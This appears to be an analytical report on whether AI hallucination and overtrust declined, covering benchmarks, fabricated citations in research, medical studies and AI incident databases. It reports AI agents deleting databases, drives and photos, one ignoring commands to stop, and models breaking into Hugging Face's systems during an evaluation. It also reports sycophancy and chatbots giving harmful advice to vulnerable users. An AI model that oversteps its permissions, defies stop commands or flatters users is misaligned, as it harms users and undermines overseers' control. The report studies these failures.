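The best score on AA-Omniscience has risen over the past year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first because it had a low hallucination rate, while GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 came next mainly because they answered more questions correctly. By autumn 2026 the best score was 54. The real improvement is probably larger, because Artificial Analysis had by then removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

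The gain doesn't seem to come from developers training their models on the questions that Artificial Analysis made public. Across 86 models, scores on the public questions were on average within 0.2 points of scores on the private ones.

Models have not always given fewer false answers as they became more accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had set a record on the test through its accuracy, not through a low hallucination rate. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 then scored seven points higher than its predecessor, even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when it was uncertain. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, had the lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 4%, which means that it answered at most 4% of all the questions incorrectly.

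These figures don't measure how often models err in ordinary use, because the questions are deliberately hard and test what a model can recall, whereas many chatbots now search the web. Google's FACTS benchmark tests recall and search separately. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, and GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. The best model overall, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 68.8% across all four parts of the benchmark. Some of the remaining third may be refusals, so the accuracy score alone can't support the article's conclusion that the model gets facts wrong about a third of the time.

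Researchers also disagree about what to count as a hallucination. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, count any unqualified statement that an expert judges incoherent, false or unverified. Under that definition, a true answer with no source could be a hallucination, while on AA-Omniscience it would be correct. They also argue that people outside a field write poor tests for it, which is a reason to be careful about applying a general score to law or medicine.

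### Tests of legal research tools

Legal research companies responded to the early scandals with products that search a database of real cases and then write from what they find. In *Hallucination Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues tested leading products of this kind and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library. Searching real cases should prevent most invented cases, but the model can still misdescribe the case it finds.

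Those rates are out of date because the products now use newer models. A later test, Harvey LAB-AA, gives AI agents 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Its current version compares every document an agent produces with the source material, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. Artificial Analysis runs the test with a panel of three judges. This scoring is closer to what a court would care about, because one invented case can ruin an otherwise good brief. But the test covers general legal work by AI agents, not the research products that Magesh examined, so it can't show whether those products have improved.

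### Verdicts on the optimistic forecasts

Suleyman predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025", which, according to Marcus, allowed a model to be wrong up to 20% of the time. Leading models exceeded that rate on hard questions. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% of the company's short factual questions. Journalists who graded chatbots' answers about the news in mid-2025 found significant accuracy problems in 20% of them.

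On easy questions, good models may have met the 20% bar before Suleyman made his forecast, in which case he predicted nothing new. The ordinary meaning of "largely eliminated" is stricter than 20%, and no test from 2025 comes close to supporting it, so his forecast was not borne out. It looks better against results from a year later. In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on only about 5% of hard questions, although Claude Fable 5.1, at about 22%, would still have missed Marcus's version of the bar.

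Altman did better with his modest claim that the problem would be in a "much, much better place" between December 2024 and June 2025. Invented court citations from the free ChatGPT had already fallen from about 25% to 1.23%, and results on NewsGuard's tests of false news claims also improved greatly between 2023 and mid-2025. The main evidence against the claim is OpenAI's own o4-mini, released in April 2025, which got 75% of the company's short factual questions wrong. But o4-mini is a small model and those questions are hard, so the forecast was right for the tasks that researchers had tested at both dates. His bolder claim, that people would no longer be talking about hallucinations, was wrong.

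Habib expected developers to solve the problem by April 2025 by preserving a model's sense of its own uncertainty, but o4-mini, released that month, declined only 1% of the questions. He was right that models would improve, since gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of them and Gemini 4 Argon now seldom answers wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. It is unclear whether Google achieved this by the method Habib described.

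| Forecast | Deadline | Position at the deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman: "largely eliminated" | 2025 | Leading models still often wrong on hard questions | Not borne out |
| Altman: a "much, much better place" | December 2024 to June 2025 | Large falls in invented citations and false news claims | Borne out |
| Altman: people stop talking about it | December 2024 to June 2025 | A new registry of court cases and constant press interest | Not borne out |
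| Crovitz: models "begin to stop" | End of 2024 | Fewer false answers, partly because of refusals | Borne out |
| Habib: solvable "within a year" | April 2025 | Models rarely declined to answer | Not borne out |

Errors fell, as the optimists predicted, but the optimists were wrong about how soon errors would nearly vanish. Bender's claim that hallucination "isn't fixable" has held so far, but a fall from 75% to 5% would matter a great deal to users even if the remaining errors never went away.

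### Invented references in published research

Fewer errors from models should lead to fewer errors in what people publish, unless people use the models more or check them less. Scientific papers allow a direct test because anyone can look up the sources they list. Each invented reference in a published paper is an error that the authors, reviewers and editor all missed.

Yin's team, which examined 111 million references, searched for every title in two large databases of scholarly work and found about 95% of them. They used a language model to set aside references to non-academic material and clean up garbled titles, then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles. Some real references still had no match, as in every year before ChatGPT, so the team didn't label any single reference as fake. They used the share of unmatched references before language models as a baseline for ordinary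 mistakes and attributed the later increase above it to hallucination.

By August 2025 that excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv (preprints mainly in mathematics, physics and computing), 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 1.91% on SSRN (social sciences and law) and 0.27% in PubMed Central (published biomedical articles). The steepest rise began in mid-2024. Hallucinated references were more common in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavier use of AI. The often quoted total of 146,932 for 2025 is a projection based on the trends up to August continuing to the end of the year.

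For PubMed Central, the team used a random 10% sample of papers from 2020 to 2025, which came to 374,807. Every paper had the same chance of selection, whether or not anyone suspected it, so the share of bad references in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the archive. A list of scandals can't provide such an estimate, because it includes a paper only after somebody has noticed a problem, and nobody records how many others that person examined. Yin's team applied the same procedure to papers from 2020 and 2025, so greater vigilance can't explain their trend, though it might explain part of the growth in court cases.

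CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University. They checked the references in 2.5 million papers that entered PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026, comparing each reference with the official record for its identification number. If the two didn't match, they searched four databases for the title, and counted the reference as fabricated if none contained it. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

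| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The system's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged was probably genuine. If those false alarms are spread evenly over the period, they account for about a third of the small count for 2023 and under 3% of the count for early 2026. The true growth would then be steeper than the table shows.

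The two studies' estimates of the rate of hallucinated references differ by a factor of more than twenty. Papers in Yin's biomedical sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% implies roughly 14 hallucinated references per 100 papers. Topaz's team found about 0.5 per 100 papers at the end of 2025.

Much of the gap probably comes from which references each team could check. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that Topaz's team verified about 97 million references that had an identification number, out of nearly 126 million. Invented references are likely to be concentrated among those without one. Yin's excess may also include some real works that became harder to match for other reasons. Both teams still found a sharp rise starting in mid-2024, and the direction of the change is what matters for the warnings about overtrust.

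Smaller studies also found increases in fields whose members ought to know the risk. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three leading conferences on language processing, the discipline that produced language models. The share with a hallucinated reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that verified cases at a large conference on computing education rose from 3 references in 2025 to 17 in 2026. In one example from that literature, the title was real but every listed author was wrong, so Yin's method, which checks only titles, would have missed it. In the Netherlands, the share of scientists' articles with hallucinated references has risen sevenfold since ChatGPT appeared, according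 to Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026).

Existing checks stop few of these errors. Yin's team estimates that 78.8% of nonexistent references sent to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't routinely audit reference lists. The team also checked the journal versions of 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of those references remained. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected.

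Most of the affected papers contain only one or two invented references, which suggests that many authors accepted an AI tool's suggestions without looking each one up. Yin's team also found that these papers' senior authors had published less before 2023 than comparable researchers (62% less on arXiv). Someone new to a field is less likely to notice that a paper with a plausible title doesn't exist. But not every case involves overtrust. Topaz's team found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts and whose owners may not care whether a reference is real.

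Mengesha and colleagues would class the trend as Escalating if exposure means published papers, because the rate of false references per paper is rising. If exposure means papers written with AI, the trend is Unclassifiable, because the number of those papers has also grown and nobody knows exactly by how much. A false reference is also not in itself an injury. Topaz plausibly warns that doctors may rely on guidelines built on papers with false references, but his team counted references and did not trace any patient's treatment back to a false one.

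### Members of the public with a chatbot

An erroneous reference in a paper shows only the result of an author's exchange with a chatbot. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recorded participants' whole exchanges with chatbots. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

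Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was no worse at choosing an action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The transcripts show that the models' advantage disappeared at two stages. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out important symptoms. Of 30 randomly selected conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. Second, participants failed to use roughly half of the correct suggestions they received.

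Participants often ignored correct advice, which is the opposite of overtrust. They were also poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 38.7% were correct, which is barely better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Two participants explained their choices by describing the AI as if it were a person, and one said it "seemed pretty confident".

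Some of the advice was dangerous. Two people described almost the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Weidinger and colleagues had invented a very similar example in 2021, in which a model mistakes an aneurysm for a hangover.

Even so, the experiment gives only limited support to the fear that chatbots will make patients act less safely. People with a chatbot did not choose worse actions than people without one, and both groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or take more care over the answer. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But better scores on medical exam questions would not be enough to show that the problem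 has gone away, because Bean and colleagues found that a model's scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using it.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the clearest measurement of whether experts catch AI errors comes from Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten were all correct, which built confidence in the product, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

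| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how many mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly without any suggestion. Some of the gap comes from the benefit of right suggestions rather than the damage from wrong ones. A product that was wrong 30% of the time might also lose its users' confidence within weeks.

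Dratsch's experiment measured automation bias, but it involved a single category on a form and no fluent text. Critics of language models argue that confident prose makes the bias worse. The review calls this plausible but identifies no studies that tested it directly.

Other experiments support Dratsch's findings, but with less detail or smaller samples. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice left them less accurate than they had been without it. Because that comparison includes a baseline, it supports the claim that bad advice does harm rather than merely failing to help. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a randomised simulation in which 20 trainee radiologists saw risk estimates from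 a language model. More advanced trainees were much less prone to automation bias, but the researchers wanted larger studies to confirm this because the sample was so small.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors made a diagnosis, saw a language model's answer and tried again. When the model's response was biased, the second attempt was often no better than the first and sometimes worse, and showing the doctors the model's reasoning did not help. Doctors who kept their original answer may have been right to disregard the model. Doctors also tended to rate the biased responses neutrally or negatively, so some may have doubted the model without finding the correct diagnosis themselves.

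This limits what surveys can add. People can doubt a tool and still act on its answer, so the risk extends beyond the British adults who told the BBC that they completely trusted AI summaries. A person who tells a pollster that they "usually check" may check only the answers that look odd and so miss plausible errors. The published references are better evidence because they record what authors did rather than what they say they do.

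### When fewer errors leave more uncaught

The record so far shows models making fewer errors and published work containing more. Both can be true if people use models more and check their answers less. In a hypothetical case, a model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but its users grow used to good answers and check 20% of them instead of 80%. If use also grows fivefold, more errors go unchecked than before.

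| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 2% |
| Share of answers that users check | 80% | 20% |
| Uncaught errors as a share of answers | 2% | 1.6% |
| Total uncaught errors | 20 | 80 |

In the earlier period, users fail to check 20% of answers, and 10% of those are wrong, so 2% of all answers contain an uncaught error. In the later period, they fail to check 80%, and 2% of those are wrong, so the share is 1.6%. The model's error rate has fallen by four-fifths, but the risk of an uncaught error per answer has fallen by only a fifth. With five times as many answers, the total number of uncaught errors is four times as large. Mengesha and colleagues would still class the trend as Mitigating.

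The example assumes that users choose which answers to check at random and always find the error when they check an answer that has one. They will miss fewer errors if they check the most doubtful answers first, and more if the remaining errors are subtler, as Bender predicted. If checks in the later period find only half of the errors in the answers checked, the uncaught share is 1.8% and the total rises to 90.

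Bender's prediction can't be judged yet because none of these experiments gave readers output from both older and newer models and compared the share of errors they caught. Nor did any of them follow the same users for several years, so the fall in checking from 80% to 20% is an assumption. If users had kept checking 80% of the answers, only 0.4% of answers in the later period would have contained an uncaught error, and the total number of uncaught errors would have stayed at 20 despite the growth in use.

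## General incident databases and the kinds of failure they record

Records from courts, newsrooms, hospitals and laboratories each cover failures in one setting. General incident databases cover everything from invented citations to car crashes, so they should be the easiest place to see whether other kinds of failure have replaced mistakes from overtrusting AI. The best-known databases do show a large shift since 2022 towards fraud and other deliberate misuse of synthetic video, voices and images. They are much weaker evidence about whether hallucination became less of a problem, because nearly all their entries come from the news.

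### How the databases work

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Contributors submit news articles and, less often, court filings, academic papers or social media posts. Human editors decide whether a submission describes a distinct event and group all reports of the same event under one number. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of those contributors submit stories they happen to come across, according to Mengesha and colleagues, so the record depends heavily on what they read.

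The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead uses a language model to sort groups of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. In October 2026 the hazards listed in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included a planned data centre in Nova Scotia and a warning about superintelligence from Elon Musk and others. The incidents included the arrest of a man accused of using an AI tool to cheat in Brazil's bar exam.

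The software finds far more stories than the contributors do, but it also counts some events more than once. It groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of an event can become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and got 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

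MIT's tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database, and a language model run by the company Arcola AI labels them by cause, type of harm and severity. In March 2026 the tracker covered 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). MIT's researchers say the model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but they advise treating the trends as only indicative.

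| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects events | Contributors and human editors | Software that scans the news | The AI Incident Database |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Harm, or an event that could lead to it | Same as the AI Incident Database |
| Size in spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | 1,366 incidents |
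| Main source of error | What contributors and editors look for | Duplicates and general articles | Wrong labels, plus any gaps in the database |

### The rising totals

The most widely quoted counts appear in Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report that draws on the AI Incident Database. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives them as 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of about 55% each year.

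For 2026 the best guide is a series of quarterly posts by Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors. They list 365 new entries between November 2025 and July 2026, slightly more in nine months than the AI Index counted for all of 2025. But many of these entries describe older events. Of the 148 entries listed for May to July, 91 describe events from 2026, 41 from 2025, and 12 from earlier years, going back as far as 2020. The other four have no date. Adding those 41 to the AI Index's figure for 2025 would raise it by 11%, and editors will probably find more, so the latest year in any such series is incomplete.

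Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, published in TIME, reports that Atherton attributes part of the growth to closer media scrutiny. AI use has also grown quickly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that business spending on the most advanced AI rose by more than 300% in 2025. If spending roughly tracks use, recorded incidents per use fell that year. The comparison is loose because many incidents involve free tools or criminals whose spending would not appear in a business survey.

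Trout and colleagues are more worried about severity, arguing that the worst incidents have grown more serious, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, stands to gain if businesses insure themselves against AI. The point is still fair, because a simple count gives a refund dispute the same weight as a death.

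### The evidence for a shift

MIT's labels are the main evidence that the kinds of failure changed. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell, while the shares involving fraud and deliberate harm rose every year, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. Across the whole database, the most common purpose MIT assigns to the AI involved is making deepfake videos, realistic fakes that usually show a real person.

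Booth used the same labels to compare individual years and found that reports of misuse by malicious actors had grown eightfold since 2022. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while harms from interacting with chatbots, such as delusions, increased. Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often. Since then, deepfake video has appeared in more incidents than all three combined.

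The finding about misinformation is recent and may not be stable. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* listed false or misleading information among the categories whose share had clearly risen since 2022, but the current version lists only fraud. The change fits Booth's report of a decline in 2025, but it also shows that one more year of data, or a batch of late entries, can alter the list.

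None of these categories exactly matches hallucination. An invented court citation could reasonably count as false information or as a lack of capability. MIT's scheme lists overreliance on AI separately, under human-computer interaction, the part that grew in 2025. By Ibrahim and colleagues' count, the share of incidents involving overreliance held fairly steady. MIT's labels are therefore evidence of a shift towards deliberate misuse, but not evidence that people became less likely to overtrust AI.

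### Deepfake fraud

Atherton (2026), reviewing the entries added between November 2025 and January 2026, wrote in *AI Incident Roundup* that "deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model." In the usual scheme, a fake video shows a politician or celebrity endorsing an investment. Scammers spread it through social media, often as an advertisement, and direct anyone who responds to a site that takes their money. Other versions use fake doctors to sell creams or diet products, or a cloned voice to convince a parent that someone has kidnapped their child.

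The entries vary widely in scale. One covers 5,000 Swedish investors who lost a total of 500 million kronor, and another covers a Florida couple whom scammers asked to pay a vet's bill for their missing puppy. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how much money people lost.

Deepfake fraud differs from the overtrust that critics of chatbots meant, because the victim trusts a familiar face or voice, usually without knowing that AI is involved, and the software works as the scammer intends. This matters for the forecasts because technical progress should affect the two harms differently. Chatbots may invent fewer citations as language models improve, but better video generators make better fakes. Booth notes that deepfake incidents increased as the fakes became more convincing and easier to make.

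Abraham and colleagues tried to find out how much of the increase was real. They examined 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and adjusted for public attention, measured by Google searches, and for the availability of the tools, measured by how many programmers had bookmarked the main deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After both adjustments, the level of incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. But bookmarks are a poor measure of how many scams were attempted. Mengesha and colleagues classed the trend in deepfake scams as Unclassifiable, partly because scammers don't report their failures.

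Abraham and colleagues also describe how easily a count of incidents gets reported as a research finding. Atherton's blog post summarised three months of new entries. Four days after it appeared, the Guardian presented it as a study in an article about industrial-scale deepfake fraud, with the words "study finds" in the headline.

### Agents that act on accounts and computers

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's accounts or computers. Atherton noticed a cluster of agent failures among the 109 entries added between February and April 2026. One coding agent reportedly deleted the database and backups of DataTalks.Club, an online learning community. Another erased a user's entire hard drive while trying to clear temporary files, and a third deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop. At the company PocketOS, an agent meant to be working on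 a test system deleted the live database.

These failures resemble the lawyer's mistake more closely than deepfake fraud does. The users gave a program permission to change or delete things, presumably because it had worked well before, and did not check each step. The consequences can be harder to reverse, though, because recovering a deleted folder requires a backup, while a lawyer can simply withdraw an invented citation before the judge rules.

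Expertise does not prevent such mistakes. An entry from the following quarter describes an agent that tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite commands to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation.

The database does not yet show a surge in such cases. Atherton counted seven agent failures and five cases of AI-related cybercrime or misuse in the batch for February to April, and 11 cases of the two kinds combined in the next, larger batch. That second batch left out several agent incidents from late July that the editors had not yet processed. Companies may also have little reason to announce that an agent deleted their own files, so the press probably never reports many of these failures.

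### What the shares conceal

A category's share of incidents can fall while its count rises. The AI Index total grew 2.4-fold between 2023 and 2025, so a category whose share halved over that period would still have about 20% more incidents. Its share would have had to fall by about 59% for the count to stay level.

Atherton's two most recent batches also run against a steady move away from hallucination. Combining a few of his categories gives the following counts:

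| Type of incident | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 22 | 27 |
| Political manipulation and misinformation | 16 | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy, news and other formal records | 10 | 19 |
| Cars, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual images | 11 | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
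| Chatbots and personal harm | 9 | 11 |
| All others | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

Errors in formal records, which include most fabricated citations, rose from 9% of the entries to 13%, while fraud fell from 20% to 18%. Atherton warns that the groups partly reflect what he was researching, so these changes shouldn't be given much weight. In the later batch, 14 of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo because he chose to search its local press for incidents that foreign media had missed.

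The court cases provide a better test, because Charlotin's registry counts them independently. Only 11 of the entries added to the AI Incident Database between May and July concern errors in court cases, while Charlotin's total grew by roughly 450 over the same three months. His registry of this one type of failure is now larger than the whole AI Incident Database was at the end of July.

If the editors had given each of those 450 or so decisions its own entry, errors in formal records would have made up nearly 80% of the batch and fraud less than 5%. Those shares would also be wrong, because newspapers report only a small fraction of scams. The published shares therefore depend mainly on how thoroughly the editors cover each subject. A database meant to help people avoid repeating mistakes can reasonably leave out most of the hundreds of nearly identical court filings. But a lawyer citing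 an invented case, which made international news the first time, probably no longer did by the two-thousandth, so this kind of failure can seem to become less common just as it becomes routine.

Late entries make this worse. Eight of the 11 court cases date from 2025 and one from 2024. The editors are still adding hallucination cases from the year when misinformation reports supposedly fell.

### Other sources and categories

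He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Human Security Consensus*, collected 1,126 incidents involving generative AI and found that "Disinformation and Hallucinations" was one of the three most common types. The other two were impersonation and fraud, and damage to people's reputation or dignity. The "Disinformation and Hallucinations" category includes both a model's mistakes, such as an invented footnote, and news that someone fabricated on purpose, such as a propaganda video, so its high ranking doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that hallucination has receded. The collection also leaves out AI that doesn't generate content, such as most facial recognition, which makes every remaining category's share look larger.

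The choice of sources can affect the results as much as the choice of categories. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied MIT's categories to a far larger collection of news, which their software grouped into 54,386 incidents. The largest category was lack of capability or robustness, at 19.8%, followed by cyberattacks and weapons at 18.2%, fraud at 11.8% and false or misleading information at 11.1%. In MIT's own analysis, malicious use is the largest group and consists mostly of fraud.

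About two-thirds of the reports that Zhang and colleagues grouped came from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI, so the sample is not neutral. Their classifier also agreed only moderately with experts on the detailed categories, and their totals combine several years, so they can't show a trend. But the failures whose share has fallen in the AI Incident Database are the most common ones in a different set of newspapers, so neither ranking reliably represents AI harm in general.

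According to the OECD's figures, AI incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share counts against the impression that AI goes wrong more and more often, but it doesn't measure the rate of harm, because much AI news is about investment, new products or politics. If journalists write twice as many articles about AI companies' stock prices, incidents will make up a smaller share of the news even if AI causes just as much harm.

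*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of harm to children, covers 1,331 incidents from three databases and finds a sharp increase in malicious use between 2023 and 2025. It attributes part of that pattern to visibility, since sexual deepfakes and grooming are alarming and fit existing crimes, while growing dependence on a chatbot rarely makes the news. The databases probably miss much of the overtrust among adults for the same reason.

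### Self-driving cars as a test of news-based records

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare a news-based record of incidents with a nearly complete one. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025.

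The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions. The two monthly counts barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing two months for late press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20. The researchers also used each source to sort the months into phases, such as a rapid increase in incidents. The two sources gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance.

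The mismatch is partly because the database includes some incidents outside California and the official reports include collisions too minor to make the news. The monthly counts, between zero and four, are also small enough for chance to affect them heavily. The comparison shows that a rise or fall over a few months in the database means very little. It does not refute MIT's finding about deepfakes, because a source that tracks monthly changes badly can still pick up a trend that lasts for years.

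The database also lacks a measure of exposure. Abraham and colleagues used official mileage for December 2020 to November 2024 to calculate incidents per million miles. The rate appeared to fall even though the count was roughly flat, but the data were too sparse to rule out chance. No company files an equivalent report on how many answers its chatbot gave or how many of those answers people acted on.

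The individual entries were more useful than the totals. Abraham and colleagues used them to trace the start of Waymo's testing in California, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023, though this also required knowledge of the industry. Car crashes leave wreckage and witnesses, and self-driving cars attract reporters. False statements by chatbots usually leave no such evidence and attract no reporters, so the news probably misses an even larger share of them.

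### Whether the failures shifted

Recorded AI incidents shifted towards fraud and other deliberate misuse. MIT's labels and Atherton's posts are not independent of each other, since both come from the same database. But the shift has lasted for several years, appears in the child-safety records from three databases, and is too large to result from one editor's searches. Marcus warned in 2023 that bad advice from chatbots was a smaller danger than misinformation and cybercrime. The entries are consistent with that ranking, though they are a poor measure of harm.

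The better records available for courts and scientific publishing do not support the claim that hallucination and overtrust gave way to these other failures. Fabricated citations kept increasing in both fields through 2025, and the general databases include too few court cases to confirm the apparent decline in 2026. The claim cannot be assessed for medicine or everyday use.

The newer kinds of failure have mostly added to the older ones. Deepfake fraud grew because fakes became cheaper and more convincing, and nothing suggests that it replaced mistakes by people who trusted a chatbot. Agent failures partly continue those mistakes, as people now let a program act without checking what it is about to do.

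## Deaths and mental health crises linked to chatbots

Harms from interacting with chatbots, which grew in 2025 according to MIT's labels, include suicides and severe delusions. Marcus predicted that 2023 would bring the first death linked to a chatbot, and this is the easiest of the warnings to check. A death was linked to a chatbot in March 2023, when a Belgian widow blamed one for her husband's suicide.

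### The Belgian case

The man was in his thirties and had become extremely anxious about climate change. He had spent six weeks in intense conversation with Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. Eliza ran on GPT-J, an openly available language model. Marcus corrected headlines that had wrongly named ChatGPT. The man's widow was convinced he would still be alive without those conversations, and a clinician also thought the chatbot was partly responsible. Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, called the case a serious precedent.

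Marcus wrote that nobody could fully establish the cause of the man's suicide, although a firm answer would have strengthened his forecast. Suicides generally have several causes, and the man was clearly vulnerable already. Marcus still saw some reason to think the chatbot had contributed, based on the widow's account and the final conversation. He thought any competent professional in that conversation would have recognised the danger and urged immediate care. The conversation is good evidence that the chatbot failed to help, but weaker evidence that it made the man's condition worse.

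Marcus's prediction came true, because it required only that people publicly link a death to a chatbot. It was not certain to come true, since far fewer people used chatbots when Marcus wrote it. A second death from 2023, of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who had confided in chatbots on the app Character.AI, became public later.

### What the courts have decided

Most of the detail about such cases now comes from lawsuits, which give one side's account. No ruling so far has decided whether a chatbot caused a death.

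| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A Florida mother sues Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide | Allegation |
| May 2025 | A federal judge lets her suit proceed | Preliminary ruling |
| August 2025 | The Raine family sues OpenAI over their 16-year-old son's suicide | Allegation |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits accuse OpenAI, four of them over suicides | Allegation |
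| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle suits over harm to teenagers | Settlement |
| February 2026 | A California judge coordinates 12 suits against OpenAI | Procedural ruling |
| April 2026 | A federal judge refuses to dismiss a suit over a murder-suicide | Procedural ruling |
| October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI | Allegation |

In the Florida case, the judge said she was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. The mother's claims could therefore go forward, but the judge did not decide whether they were true. The January 2026 settlement, reported in a CNN article that Mengesha and colleagues cite, does not establish the cause of any death either. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

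Most of the later suits are against OpenAI. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and deepened his hopelessness, as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. These claims don't contradict the parents' allegations, and the company also acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken during long conversations.

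The plaintiffs in the November 2025 lawsuits allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to Fortune (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its users.

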